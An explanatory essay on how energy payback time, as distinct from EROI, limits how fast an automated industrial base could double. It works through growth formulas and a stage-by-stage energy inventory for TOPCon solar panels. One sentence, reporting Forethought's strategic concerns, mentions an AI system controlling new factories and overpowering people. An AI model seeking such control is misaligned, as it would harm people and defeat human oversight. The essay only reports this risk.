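# Energy payback time and energy return on investment as limits on how fast an automated industrial base can double

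## What energy payback says about how fast machines could multiply

Energy payback time is how long a generator must run to produce as much energy as it took to build. Engineers use it to compare power sources and to check that a source returns more energy than goes into it. If machines could run mines, factories and building sites without human labour, they could build more machines, which could build more again, and all of them would need power. Generators take energy to build, so their payback time would limit how fast this industrial base could grow.

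Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a solar panel that takes 100 units of energy to build from raw materials and yields 10 units a day, so it repays its energy in ten days. If all its output goes to the panel factory, it needs ten days to supply the energy for a second panel, however fast the factory works. A large fleet doubles sooner, in about seven days, because new panels add their own output along the way. A thousand panels yield 10,000 units on the first day, enough to build a hundred more, which add their output on the second day. An economy that takes all its power from these panels cannot keep growing faster than the panels multiply, even if its steel and robots were free. It could grow faster for a while by doing more with each unit of energy, but such savings run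 out.

### Embodied energy, energy return and growth

The 100 units in the example are the panel's embodied energy, which is all the energy used to make it, from mining the raw materials to installing the finished product. Dozens of firms each use part of this energy, so analysts estimate the total by life-cycle assessment, a standard method of adding up the energy and materials that a product uses from mining to disposal. The total depends on what the analyst includes. One analyst may include the battery that supplies power at night or the cable that carries power to a factory, while another leaves both out, which is partly why published payback times differ.

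Energy return on investment, or EROI, is the energy a source delivers over its life divided by the energy spent to obtain it. A solar panel that takes 100 units of energy to make and delivers 10,000 units over a 1,000-day life has an EROI of 100. A source with an EROI below one uses more energy than it returns.

The difference between EROI and payback time matters a great deal for growth, though both draw on the same data and people sometimes treat them as interchangeable. If the panel lasted 10,000 days, its EROI would rise to 1,000, but the fastest possible growth of the fleet would hardly change, because almost every panel in a fleet that doubles every week is young. A generator that also takes 100 units of energy to build but yields only 1 a day for 10,000 days has an EROI of 100, the same as the original panel. However, it needs 100 days to return the energy used to build it, so a fleet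 of such generators could grow only a tenth as fast. Payback time is therefore the better guide to how quickly a society can expand, while EROI better indicates how much energy a settled society has left over for other uses.

A growth rate is the fraction by which a quantity grows in a given time, and the doubling time is how long it takes to double at that steady rate. Something that grows 10% a year doubles in about seven years, and at 20% it takes a bit under four. A maximum growth rate therefore implies a minimum doubling time, and writers on the subject switch between the two, sometimes confusingly.

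### What a floor on doubling time rules out

If an economy's generators take a year to produce as much energy as was used to make them, the economy cannot double every month on their power alone. The payback time sets a lower limit on the doubling time, but it does not determine whether the economy would double every year, every decade or never. Growth may be slower than the limit allows because people consume most of the output, because the factories that make the generators also take energy to build before they produce anything, or because some other industry takes longer to copy itself than the generators do.

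In his model of a fully automated economy, Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, finds that output could double roughly every year, but only every 20 months if the economy's owners reinvested just half of that output. Both figures describe only what the machinery would permit. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, thinks that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion to be possible but reveal "very little about its likelihood". That seems right, and it applies even more to a payback calculation, which covers a single input.

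The floor applies only to machines that run on power from generators they have built themselves. A small robot industry that draws on the existing grid can double faster than its future panels could repay their own energy, because other people's power stations supply the energy. The limit starts to matter when the robots' demand grows large relative to the grid. Something similar happens in Binder's account of the transition, where robot production climbs from near zero to tens of millions of units within a few years, while electricity generation, already a large, capital-intensive industry, takes about four years to double the first time and another two years the second.

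The shortest possible doubling time also depends on the generator. If a panel takes half as much energy to make and produces the same output, the shortest doubling time halves. A payback time measured on today's panels therefore limits only an economy that builds those panels, and a forecast about better technology needs a separate argument.

### Why the doubling time of an automated base matters

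An automated base is a set of mines, factories, machines and generators that could run and copy itself without human labour. No single robot needs to be able to copy itself. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) describes an array of machines, spread across many factories, in which machines would make parts for machines that make parts for other machines, and only the whole array could reproduce.

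Nothing like this exists, and growth today is limited by the supply of workers, since a firm can order more lathes but not more machinists. Rich economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest replacing worn-out equipment. Binder argues that they do so because extra factories would stand idle without staff. If artificial intelligence and robots could do the work of the staff, the labor shortage would disappear and output could go into more capacity. Growth would then compound as fast as the machines could copy themselves.

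Small differences in doubling time lead to very large differences in size. After a decade, an economy that doubles every twenty years is about 1.4 times as big, one that doubles every two years is 32 times as big, and one that doubles every year is about a thousand times as big, if land and raw materials hold out. Forecasts based on one-year and two-year doubling times therefore differ about thirtyfold after ten years.

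In their Forethought essay, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson care about doubling time mainly for strategic reasons. Fast doubling could let a country with a lead in AI and robotics build a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world. It could also mean that an AI system that controlled new factories and infrastructure would be able to overpower people sooner, and it would feed more energy and computing power back into AI development. Binder illustrates the military advantage by noting that, with yearly doubling, a two-year head start means four times the production.

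### From nuclear programmes to robot factories

Energy analysts faced this problem in the 1970s, when several countries planned to build nuclear stations quickly and critics asked whether, for years, such a fast-growing programme might use more energy than it delivered. Solar engineers in the 1970s and 1980s applied similar arithmetic, more optimistically, to the "solar breeder", a panel factory that runs on its own panels.

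The breeder idea still has supporters. Open Source Ecology's *The Energy Question Has an Easy Solution* starts with 1 megawatt of panels that have a payback time of half a year, uses half of their output to make more panels, and reaches 20 terawatts in about 17 years, enough by its estimate to replace the world's energy supply. The arithmetic is correct, since this growth takes about 24 doublings of a little over eight months each. The 17 years is a floor in the sense above, and Open Source Ecology acknowledges that capital, manufacturing scale-up, materials and coordination would be the real constraints.

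Stuart Staniford brought robots into the discussion in *Robots vs Relocalists* (2010), a post on his blog Early Warning. He was answering the writer John Michael Greer, who had argued that the end of cheap energy would make human workers a better bargain than machines. Staniford imagined two societies with equal areas of land in the same climate. One consists of vegetarian gardeners, and the other has no people, only intelligent machines powered by solar panels.

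He then compared how much sunlight people and machines turn into work. Crops turn about 1% of sunlight into food energy and human muscles turn about 20% of that into work, which leaves 0.2%. Solar panels turn 10% of sunlight into electricity, the grid loses 6.5% of that, and electric motors deliver 85% of the rest as work, which leaves about 8%, or 7% for mobile robots that also lose some energy in their batteries. Machines therefore get about forty times as much work from the same sunlight.

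Several readers objected that Staniford had left out the energy needed to make the panels and the machines. He had said that he was counting only operating energy, as a first approximation, and would leave the rest to a later post. Including the panels would have changed his result little. If a panel lasts 25 years and takes one to four years to repay its energy, replacing worn-out panels uses 4% to 16% of the output, and the advantage stays above thirtyfold. Replacing the other machinery could take much more energy, but nobody in the discussion had a number for it. Staniford also assumed that both societies had already filled their land. Payback time matters most before then, while the machines are still spreading, and he did not estimate how long that would take.

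In a 2025 research note that Forethought labelled rough, Hadshar and Davidson used two methods to estimate how fast the number of robots could grow. They concluded that it might at first take "on the order of a year" to double, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI labour to direct it. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

The first method compares the value factories add each year with the value of the factories themselves. In 2022, American manufacturing added value equal to about half of its physical capital, so if all that value took the form of new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four, and Hadshar and Davidson settled on roughly a year or less. The second method estimates how quickly a humanoid robot would pay for itself. A robot that cost about $100,000 and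 worked around the clock at the rate of a very productive worker would do work worth about $240,000 a year, paying for itself in five months. Hadshar and Davidson lengthened this to between one and two years, because expansion would require building new factories quickly rather than renting existing ones. They then shortened it somewhat to account for savings on human labour. They trusted this method less than the first.

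Both routes measure everything in dollars, so energy enters only as a cost within prices. The first route counts only manufacturers' capital, which leaves out the power stations that a doubled manufacturing sector would need. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *The Industrial Explosion*, one reader wrote that a solar-powered factory that copies itself must collect enough energy to make the panels for its daughter factory. A meta-analysis of solar studies put the time this takes at one to four years, depending on the type of panel, and a study of a Brazilian wind turbine gave about half a year. The reader took these figures as hard minimum doubling times, and added that the factory would also need storage for cloudy or windless spells because aluminium smelters and chip factories cannot shut down for long. Overall, the reader expected a copy to take years.

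Another participant replied that there is no hard physical reason a panel must take a year, rather than a day or two, to generate the energy used to make it. Duckweed, a small floating plant that lives on sunlight, can double in about a day or two. The first reader mostly agreed. Solar cells are already fairly close to their maximum efficiency, so in this reader's view a shorter payback would have to come from panels that take less energy to make, and that energy could be reduced only until the panels became too flimsy to survive a windstorm.

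The objection was a good one, but weaker than its author thought, because a payback time is not quite a doubling time. With full and continuous reinvestment, a one-year payback allows doubling in about eight months, which is compatible with Hadshar and Davidson's estimate. A four-year payback would raise the minimum doubling time to nearly three years and rule out their estimate for a base that ran on solar power alone. Much therefore depends on which end of this range describes present panels. Duckweed is weaker evidence than it seems, since it shows that a collector of sunlight can repay its energy in days, but not that a collector which delivers electricity can do so. Binder makes much the same point about fast-growing algae, which cannot generate electricity or move energy over long distances.

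Hadshar and Davidson had used fruit flies, whose numbers can double in days, to suggest an upper bound on how fast robots might eventually multiply. In the same thread, a reader asked why evolution should have found the fastest possible replicator, and one of the two conceded that "upper bound" was the wrong term. Fruit flies show that a certain speed is possible, while an energy payback time limits how fast growth can be with a given generator, so one kind of evidence can't replace the other. The same author noted that the essay had implicitly assumed that all output is reinvested in growth. At today's reinvestment share of about 20%, doubling would take five times as long.

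Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which he began posting to LessWrong in 2026, brought the two lines of thought together. Part 1 assumes that free robots or AIs replace every worker, and uses American input-output tables, official statistics on what each industry buys from every other, to compute the fastest the economy could then grow. In Part 4, Binder finds that energy production is the slowest part of the economy to repay itself with current technology, but that a stripped-down solar power system might do so in days or weeks.

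Binder's headline estimate of roughly yearly doubling matches the Forethought figure, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the two estimates are not fully independent. Hadshar and Davidson thank Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the factory comparison, and Arnscheidt also did early work on the project that became Binder's series. There are few other calculations to compare with these. Epoch AI's *The Missing Half of AI Futurism Debates* calls for engineering studies of what an army of capable AIs could build, and cites Binder's work on energy as the only public example its writers could think of.

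## Turning a payback time into a shortest doubling time

Take a fleet of identical solar panels that need no energy to run, never wear out and start work as soon as they leave the factory. The owners put all of the output into making more panels. Let P be the fleet's output in units of energy per year and T the payback time in years. A panel that yields one unit a year and repays its energy in T years must have taken T units to make, so each extra unit of yearly output costs T units of energy. Over a short time dt the fleet produces P × dt units, enough to add P × dt / T to its yearly output. Dividing by dt gives the speed at which output rises:

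dP/dt = P / T

The growth rate g is this speed divided by current output, so g = 1/T. A quantity that grows at a constant rate g doubles in ln 2 / g years, where ln 2 (the natural logarithm of 2) is about 0.69. The shortest possible doubling time is therefore about 0.69 T, so panels with a one-year payback could double in number in about 8.3 months.

The rate g is continuous, meaning that growth compounds at every moment. At g = 1 per year, a fleet ends the year 2.72 times as large as it began, a rise of 172%, not 100%. The continuous rate and the annual percentage increase are close at 5% a year but differ a lot at the speeds discussed here.

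### Why the answer is 0.69 T and not T

A single panel takes the payback time T to produce the energy needed to make a second one, but a fleet can double sooner because new panels can help make more panels before T has passed. The article published just before *A Question of Boundaries* (2023) on the Bountiful Energy blog illustrates this with a dark warehouse. Suppose the payback time is one year and the owners store every new panel in the warehouse until 31 December. The fleet then doubles in exactly one year. If they empty the warehouse every six months, the fleet grows by half each time and ends the year at 2.25 times its original size. Emptying it every month gives (1 + 1/12)^12, or 2.61, and every day gives 2.71. If every panel goes straight to work, the fleet reaches the limit of e, about 2.718, by the end of the year and doubles after 8.3 months.

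### Reinvesting only part of the output

No society would spend all its energy on building generators. If the owners reinvest a share s of the output and use the rest for other things, the energy available for new panels falls to s × P and the growth rate to

g = s / T

With a one-year payback and 30% reinvested, doubling takes 0.69 / 0.3, or 2.3 years.

The same relation gives the share of its output that a fleet must reinvest to grow at rate g, s = gT. Panels with a two-year payback need 60% of their output to grow at a rate of 0.3 a year, and all of it at 0.5. Gutowski, Gershwin and Bounassisi (2010), in *Energy Payback for Energy Systems Ensembles During Growth*, call the rate at which a fleet produces no net energy the critical growth rate. A fleet that expands faster than this needs energy from other power stations, even if each panel repays its own energy many times over. They also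 identify an optimum rate, which yields the most net energy. In a simple version of the calculation, a fleet that has grown at rate g for t years has a surplus proportional to e^(gt) × (1 − gT), which peaks at g = 1/T − 1/t. For the two-year panels and a ten-year horizon, the best rate is 0.4 a year. A faster-growing fleet would be larger by then but would have less surplus, because more of its output would go into new panels.

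The owners can also reinvest different shares of the output from old and new capacity. Bountiful Energy describes a society that gives up 1% of its present energy to start a new fleet and then reinvests everything the new panels produce. With a one-year payback, this multiplies the energy supply by a hundred in 9.2 years, against 4.6 years if the society put all its energy into growth from the start. Starting with a hundredth of the energy only doubles the time, because each tenfold cut in the starting size adds ln 10 × T, or about 2.3 payback times.

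Such a plan would be wasteful, since most of the panels would come out in the final year and the factories would then have nothing to do. The blog's more sensible version spreads production evenly over 25 years, about the life of a panel. It also allows seven years to build the factories and six years of exponential growth from the 1% start, until the new panels can power the full production line. The whole plan takes about 38 years, and the payback time matters only during the six years of exponential growth.

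### The delay between spending energy and getting it back

Silicon has to pass from furnace to crystal to wafer to cell, and finished panels wait in ports and on building sites. Let D be the time between spending energy on a panel and its first output. The panels that start work today took their energy from the fleet as it was D years ago, when it was smaller by a factor of e^(gD). The growth rate therefore falls from 1/T to 1/(T × e^(gD)), which rearranges to

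g × T × e^(gD) = 1

Ordinary algebra cannot isolate g here, but trial and error finds it quickly. With a one-year payback and a half-year delay, the left side is 1.65 at g = 1, 0.64 at g = 0.5, and almost exactly 1 at g = 0.70. The doubling time is therefore about 11.8 months, compared with 8.3 months without the delay.

For short delays, one can add D to the payback time. In this case, 0.69 × (T + D) gives 12.5 months, which is slightly too long. The shortcut fails if the delay is much longer than the payback time. A fleet of generators with a payback time of one month and a build time of a year could double in about 4.5 months, even if the builders used all the energy on the first day of construction. The shortcut gives nine months. The fleet can double in less time than it takes to build one generator because the builders start new generators continuously and always have several doublings'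 worth under construction.

Builders do not usually spend all the energy on the first day. If they spend it evenly over a construction time D, the condition becomes T × (e^(gD) − 1) / D = 1, and panels with a one-year payback time and a half-year construction time double in 10.3 months. Using a published construction time as D therefore requires knowing when during construction the builders spend the energy.

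In the warehouse example, panels go up in monthly batches. A panel finished on the first day of the month waits the whole month and one finished on the last day hardly waits, so the average wait is half a month. With D set to half a month, the delay formula gives the example's yearly factor of 2.61. Bountiful Energy attributes this factor to panels that go up one month after manufacture, but if every panel waited a full month, the factor would be 2.52 and the fleet would double in 9.0 months.

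### Panels that wear out

To include a lifetime of L years, count everything the factories have ever made. In steady growth this total grows at the same rate g as the working fleet. The part of it older than L years is scrap, and makes up a fraction e^(−gL) of the total, because that is how large the total was L years ago compared with today. The working fleet is the remaining 1 − e^(−gL). Each year the factories add g times the total, while the fleet can supply energy for 1/T of its own size. Setting the two equal gives

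g × T = 1 − e^(−gL)

A stock of panels with a ten-year payback and a 25-year life would double in 6.9 years if the panels never wore out, and in 7.8 years once retirement is included. With a one-year payback and the same life, retirement makes almost no difference, because only about one in 70 billion of all the panels ever made has been retired. Lifetime matters little if it is several times the payback time. Even panels that repaid their energy in one year and failed after two could double in 10.4 months.

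The right-hand side is also the fraction of a fleet's output that remains after scrapping, so all of the corrections so far combine into one equation:

g × T × e^(gD) = s × (1 − e^(−gL))

The equation has a positive solution only if s × L is greater than T, which means the energy a generator contributes to new construction over its life must exceed the energy used to build it. A fleet of panels with a ten-year payback time and a 25-year life cannot grow on its own power unless its owners reinvest more than 40% of the output.

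Kessides and Wade (2010), in *Towards a Sustainable Global Energy Supply Infrastructure*, find the same threshold with a slightly different model, which has one equation for working capacity and another for capacity under construction. In the symbols used here, their result simplifies to (g + 1/L) × (1 + gD) = s/T. Lemoine (2025), in *Climbing the Energy Ladder*, uses an economic model of how different energy sources affect long-run growth and derives essentially the same formula without the delay. In that formula, growth equals the yearly return on reinvested energy times the reinvested share, minus the rate of wear-out.

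Both models retire a constant fraction of the fleet each year, whatever its age. This makes them easy to solve, but it scraps new panels as readily as old ones, and a growing fleet consists mostly of new panels. For the ten-year payback and 25-year life, s/T − 1/L gives a doubling time of 11.6 years, compared with 7.8 years if every panel lasts exactly 25 years. The gap widens when growth is slow. Using data published in 2002 for solar power in Japan, with a payback of 4.76 years, a 30-year life, a year of construction and 20% reinvested, Kessides and Wade calculate that solar would take 82.9 years to double. If every panel lasted exactly 30 years, the combined equation would give about 46 years. Real panels fail at various ages, but probably not often in their first few years, so a fixed life seems more accurate for a young fleet. Growth is very slow in either case, because a panel that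 reinvests a fifth of its output needs 24 of its 30 years to supply the energy for its own replacement.

Lemoine also makes explicit the payback rule's assumption that energy is the only input panel-making cannot do without. Output can grow in proportion to itself only if this is true. In his model, such growth happens if panels are productive enough and either energy can replace labour and machinery along the manufacturing chain or robots make both the panels and more robots. Otherwise, the other inputs limit energy output to growing no faster than the population, however short the payback time. An automated base falls under the robot case, so the assumption fits it better than it fits today's solar industry.

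### Running inputs and energy replication time

Most generators use some energy while they operate, for pumps, maintenance or mining fuel. A calculation of doubling time should subtract this running energy from the generators' output instead of adding it to the energy used to build them, because a generator doesn't need its lifetime's running energy before it starts.

Bountiful Energy builds this into a measure called energy replication time:

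energy replication time = upfront energy / (yearly output − yearly running inputs)

In the blog's first example, a set of panels takes 1 megawatt-year to build, yields 1.1 megawatts and uses 0.1 megawatts to run. Its net output is 1 megawatt, so it produces enough energy to build another set in one year. The second example is an imaginary fusion reactor that yields 1,000 megawatts and needs 100 megawatts for the lasers that ignite its fuel. A cable could carry that 100 megawatts from the reactor's output back to its input, which leaves 900 megawatts for building the next reactor.

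Standard payback time, in the blog's account, counts all the energy a device requires as if it were used at the start, including the energy for disposal. Replication time, by contrast, counts only the energy needed upfront to build a new device and get it running, so it can be used directly in the growth formulas. Leaving out disposal makes little difference if growth is fast. A fleet that doubles every year is 2^25, or about 33 million, times larger by the time a 25-year panel needs dismantling, so the energy to dismantle it is negligible compared with the fleet's output. If a fleet takes 20 years to double, disposal matters, and replication time would need a term for it.

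Usage of "payback time" varies, however, and some published figures are already close to replication times. Kessides and Wade subtract running inputs from output in their payback formula, though they include decommissioning in the upfront energy. T in the formulas above should be the replication time, so a published payback time should go into 0.69 T only after checking which energy inputs it counts. For a fast-growing fleet, the upfront energy should also include a share of the energy spent on the factories.

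### Why EROI alone fixes no doubling time

EROI and payback time are easy to convert into each other if a generator needs energy only at the start. Lloyd and Forest (2010) give the usual relation:

EROI = lifetime / payback time

A panel that lasts 25 years and has an energy payback time of 2.5 years has an EROI of 10. Calculating the payback time from the EROI, and then the doubling time, also requires the panel's lifetime.

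A generator's EROI and lifetime do not determine its shortest doubling time if it also uses energy while it runs. Consider two sources that each yield one unit of energy a year for 25 years and use 2.5 units in total, so that both have an EROI of 10. The first uses all 2.5 units in construction, so its payback time is 2.5 years and its shortest doubling time is 21 months. The second uses 0.25 units in construction and the other 2.25 while it runs, or 0.09 a year. Its net output is 0.91 units a year, its replication time is 0.25 / 0.91, or 0.27 years, and its shortest doubling time is about 2.3 months, roughly a ninth of the first source's.

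*Deriving an Improved Dynamic EROI to Provide Better Information for Energy Planners* (Kessides and Wade, 2011) shows this with coal and wind power. It splits the inverse of EROI into the fraction of lifetime output used for construction and the fraction used for operation. The energy in the coal itself does not count as an input. The data come from the same 2002 study of Japanese power plants as the solar figures, and Kessides and Wade warn that they are badly out of date for wind.

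| | Coal | Wind |
|---|---|---|
| EROI | 6 | 6 |
| Share of lifetime output used in construction | 0.4% | 10.6% |
| Share of lifetime output used in operation | 16.3% | 6.1% |
| Payback time | 0.15 years | 3.39 years |
| Construction time | 4 years | 1 year |
| Doubling time at 20% reinvested, as published | 1.3 years | 28.5 years |
| The same, with a fixed lifetime and construction time | 2.0 years | 18 years |

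The last row applies the combined equation to the same inputs. The published coal figure seems to be wrong, because the paper's own formula gives about 1.6 years for the printed inputs. Either way, two sources with the same EROI can differ about tenfold or more in doubling time.

Payback time is a better guide than EROI to how fast an energy source can grow, although Kessides and Wade conclude that neither captures it. Their 2010 paper calculates doubling times for seven sources, from 1.1 years for oil and gas to 82.9 years for solar. If coal's doubling time is taken as 1.6 years, the sources rank in exactly the same order by doubling time as by payback time. Hydropower has the highest EROI of the seven, at 50, but takes longer to double than coal, which has an EROI of 6. Construction time can change the order where payback times are very short, but a payback time net of running inputs provides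 most of the information needed to estimate how fast a source can grow.

In Lemoine's model, EROI is also an unreliable guide to whether output per person will grow. Some writers treat a high EROI as a sign of safety from a "net energy cliff", a level of EROI below which society has too little energy left over. In the model this threshold is one plus the rate of population growth, but EROI itself depends on how much energy producers choose to use in place of other inputs. In one simulation, the economy-wide EROI falls to about 1.05, just above a threshold of 1.01, while solar panels multiply and output per person keeps rising. In a simulation of an economy running on oil wells, EROI is negative at first and later rises above the threshold, yet output per person keeps shrinking.

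### Fleets with more than one kind of generator

If an automated base draws on several energy sources in fixed proportions, its energy payback time is the average of theirs, weighted by each source's share of output. Adding one unit of output from a mix of 60% nuclear and 40% wind takes the energy needed to build 0.6 units of nuclear and 0.4 of wind. With the 2002 payback times of 0.11 years for nuclear and 3.39 years for wind, the average is 1.42 years, nearly all of it from wind.

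Kessides and Wade report that this mix could double in 1.95 years with 20% reinvested. That looks too fast, because a payback time of 1.42 years gives 0.69 × 1.42 / 0.2, or about 4.9 years, even with no delay and no retirement. The difference arises because they average the sources' growth rates rather than their payback times. Averaging growth rates would be right if the builders split the energy they invest 60 to 40, but then almost all the new output would be nuclear and the mix would not stay at 40% wind. For fast growth, an industrial base should therefore expand the source with the shortest payback time first and add the others later, unless it needs the mix for another reason, such as steady supply.

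### Checking a published estimate

Open Source Ecology's solar breeder would grow from 1 megawatt to 20 terawatts in about 17 years, which agrees with the simple rule g = s/T. The breeder has a payback time of half a year and reinvests half of its output, so the rule gives a growth rate of 1 per year. At that rate, growing by a factor of 20 million, whose natural logarithm is 16.8, takes 16.8 years.

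Wear-out makes no visible difference to the time needed to grow from 1 megawatt to 20 terawatts, since panels that last 25 years would all still be working. A one-month delay between spending energy and getting output lengthens that time to 18 years, and a half-year delay lengthens it to 24. Starting with 1 gigawatt instead of 1 megawatt saves only 6.9 years. If the 1 megawatt is the panels' rated output in full sun and the 20 terawatts is round-the-clock consumption, the fleet must be several times larger. For panels that average a fifth of their rated output, this adds 1.6 years.

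The plan also leaves its factories with little to make if growth stops at 20 terawatts, a problem that Bountiful Energy avoids by building at a steady pace. At that point, 63% of the panels are less than a year old, which means the factories can add more than 12 terawatts a year. Until the reinvestment ends, the rest of the world can use only half of the 20 terawatts, because the other half is going into new panels.

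Open Source Ecology wants to cut the payback time to a quarter of a year, a goal it calls impossible. Under the simple rule this would halve the time to 8.4 years. With a half-year delay the saving is proportionally smaller, from 24 years to about 15, because a shorter payback does not shorten the steps between the furnace and the start of power generation.

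## Calculating the payback time of a solar panel, and how it has fallen

A solar system's payback time depends on its yearly energy yield, which is easy to estimate, and on the energy that goes into it, which is harder. A dozen kinds of factory use some of that input, partly as electricity and partly as fuel, and the result depends on how the analyst adds the two together.

This calculation uses one kilowatt of TOPCon panels, the type that made up 55% of the silicon panel market in 2024. TOPCon cells are named for an extremely thin oxide layer that reduces electrical losses. A panel's rating is its output in standard test sunlight of 1,000 watts per square metre. TOPCon panels turn 23.2% of sunlight into electricity, so each square metre is rated at 232 watts, and one kilowatt covers 4.3 square metres.

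### Where the factory data come from

The efficiency and market share figures come from *Life Cycle Inventories of Photovoltaic Systems 2026* (2026), which also has the most recent factory data. The report is from IEA PVPS, a solar research programme under the International Energy Agency, and lists the materials, energy and waste of each production step for use in life-cycle assessments.

The silicon data exist because France has, since 2013, taken the carbon footprint of panels into account in its public tenders for solar plants. A manufacturer can accept official default values for each production step or pay consultants to assess its own factory over twelve months. Panels from a mainly Chinese supply chain would probably exceed the tenders' carbon limit if default values were used for every step, so manufacturers had a strong reason to have their factories assessed. The certification body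 Certisolis checked the documents, and ADEME, the French agency for ecological transition, gave final approval. Auditors could also visit the factories.

The inventory uses 83 of an initial 89 of these assessments from 2022 to 2025, and 82 of the 83 cover factories in China. It excludes factories that mostly made older kinds of wafer, fills some gaps with averages from the other factories, and gives larger plants more weight in the final figures. Twenty-three of the factories make finished panels and the other sixty make components. Together they represent about 29% of the world's capacity for purified silicon, 16% for wafers, 7% for cells and 9% for panels.

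IEA PVPS warns that this sample may lean towards low-carbon producers. Clean electricity contracts do not affect the inventory, because it applies national average power mixes to every factory. But factories that sell to France may be more modern and waste less material than others, which would make the data slightly too favourable for the industry as a whole. Any such bias matters less when estimating a growth limit, since the builders of an automated base would presumably copy good factories.

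### Energy in, stage by stage

Production starts with quartz, which an electric arc furnace turns into raw silicon. The furnace uses 12 kWh of electricity per kilogram of silicon. It also consumes coke, charcoal and other forms of carbon, which remove the oxygen from the quartz. Burning that carbon instead would release roughly 14 kWh per kilogram of silicon.

Raw silicon is 98% to 99% pure, but solar cells need far purer material, called polysilicon. Most producers use the Siemens process, in which silicon settles out of a gas onto rods that an electric current heats to more than 1,000°C. This process uses 52.7 kWh of electricity and 5.9 kWh of heat per kilogram. A newer method grows silicon on small grains suspended in a stream of gas at 600 to 700°C, and uses 10.8 kWh of electricity and 6.7 kWh of heat per kilogram. IEA PVPS assumes that 92% of polysilicon comes from the Siemens process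 and 8% from the newer one. A kilowatt of panels needs about 2 kg of polysilicon, which takes 125 kWh of electricity and 42 kWh of fuel and heat to make, including the arc furnace.

The next factory melts the polysilicon and pulls a single round crystal, or ingot, from the melt. *Environmental Life Cycle Assessment of Electricity from PV systems* (Stucki, Götz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier IEA PVPS update based on 2023 data, gives 13.5 kWh of electricity per kilogram for this step. The wafers are nearly square, so a good deal of each round ingot goes back into the melt. An ingot 247 mm across has a cross-section of 479 square centimetres but yields wafers of only 330, so the saw removes 31% of it.

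A kilowatt of panels needs about 4.3 square metres of wafer, after allowing for the gaps between cells and for breakage. Each wafer is 130 micrometres thick, and the saw turns another 50 micrometres into dust. The wafers and dust together contain 1.8 kg of silicon, cut from 2.6 kg of ingot. The crystal-pulling furnaces use about 35 kWh to make that ingot.

In the 2023 data, slicing takes 2.7 kWh per square metre of wafer and assembling the finished panel takes 3.6 kWh per square metre. For making the cells, the step in between, *Life Cycle Inventories and Analysis of PV Systems* (Stucki, 2026) gives 16.6 or 19.9 kWh per square metre of cell in a sample table from the new inventory, depending on how the factory applies one of the coatings. These two values come from a 2019 study of manufacturing costs, not from the 83 factories, and are about twice the 9.7 kWh in the 2023 data. With the average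 of the two, cells add 72 kWh per kilowatt. With the 2023 value they would add 39, which would lower the total for the whole system by about 3%.

According to the inventory, the panel also contains 42 kg of glass, 5.4 kg of plastics and a 4.6 kg aluminium frame. Round values typical of those industries are enough to estimate the energy used to make these materials, because an error of a third in any one value would change the total by only about 4%. Per kilogram, glass takes about 2.5 kWh of heat and 0.5 kWh of electricity, new aluminium takes about 15 kWh of electricity and 10 kWh of fuel, and plastics take about 20 kWh of oil and gas, part of which becomes the plastic itself.

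The inverter, which converts the panels' direct current to the grid's alternating current, also takes energy to make, as do the mounting frames and cables. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV*, which reports figures from the German research institute Fraunhofer ISE, attributes 0.46 years of a 1.28-year European payback to this equipment, or 36%. In Stucki's 2026 results, everything except the panels accounts for 37% of a rooftop system's greenhouse gas emissions. The two shares are close, although one measures emissions rather than energy, so 37% is a reasonable assumption for the equipment's share of the energy. The estimate below also assumes that making this equipment takes electricity and fuel in the same proportions as making the panels.

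| Energy to make and install 1 kW of panels | Electricity (kWh) | Fuel and heat (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw silicon | 26 | 30 |
| Polysilicon | 99 | 12 |
| Ingots | 35 | – |
| Wafers | 12 | – |
| Cells | 72 | – |
| Panel assembly | 16 | – |
| Glass | 21 | 105 |
| Aluminium frame | 69 | 46 |
| Plastics | – | 107 |
| Inverter, mounting and cables | 205 | 176 |
| Total | 555 | 476 |

The table leaves out process gases, chemicals, transport and the factories themselves, so the true totals are somewhat higher. The last row of inputs, which covers the inverter, mounting and cables, is the least certain. If Fraunhofer's 0.46 years refers to a place where a kilowatt of panels yields about 1,000 kWh a year, these parts would take about 70% more energy than the table shows.

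### Electricity out

A system's yearly output is the sunlight that falls on its panels, multiplied by their efficiency and by a performance ratio that covers losses from heat, dirt, wiring and the inverter. At a sunny site that receives 1,700 kWh per square metre a year, with a performance ratio of 80%, one square metre of TOPCon panel yields 1,700 × 0.232 × 0.8, or about 316 kWh a year. A kilowatt of these panels covers 4.3 square metres and yields 1,360 kWh a year.

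The yield per kilowatt depends only on the site and the losses, because a more efficient panel produces more electricity per square metre but needs proportionally less area for each kilowatt. Higher efficiency shortens the payback time by reducing the glass, silicon and mounting that each kilowatt needs.

IEA PVPS gives a world average yield of 1,300 kWh per kilowatt a year, with national averages from 760 in Norway to 1,733 in South Africa. Some published yields are averages over a panel's life. For a European roof, Stucki and colleagues use 976 kWh, a figure that allows for a loss of 0.7% of output each year for 30 years. The same system would yield about 1,090 kWh when new. Since most panels in a fast-growing fleet are new, a growth calculation should use the yield when new.

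### Dividing in primary energy and in electricity

The inputs in the table can't be added directly, because a power station uses more than a kilowatt-hour of heat to generate a kilowatt-hour of electricity. At 35% efficiency, it burns 2.86 kWh of fuel for each kilowatt-hour it generates. Most published studies therefore convert everything to primary energy equivalent. They divide the system's electricity input and output by 0.35 and leave the fuel input unchanged.

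Call the electricity input E, the fuel input F and the yearly output Y. The payback time is then

(E / 0.35 + F) / (Y / 0.35) = (E + 0.35 F) / Y

For the kilowatt in the table, at the world average yield, this gives (555 + 167) / 1,300, or 0.56 years.

This is the right calculation for someone who wants to know how long a panel takes to save as much fuel as it cost, because each kilowatt-hour of solar power lets a power station burn 2.86 kWh less. An automated base that runs on its own panels has no power station to turn down. It has to provide the heat for its glass furnaces with electricity from the panels, and a kilowatt-hour of electricity in a simple electric heater provides one kilowatt-hour of heat, not 2.86. If r is the electricity needed to replace one unit of fuel, the payback time in delivered electricity is

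(E + r F) / Y

With r = 1, the payback time in the example is (555 + 476) / 1,300, or 0.79 years, about 40% longer than when calculated in primary energy. If the equipment around the panels takes 70% more energy, as Fraunhofer's figure may imply, the payback time is about one year.

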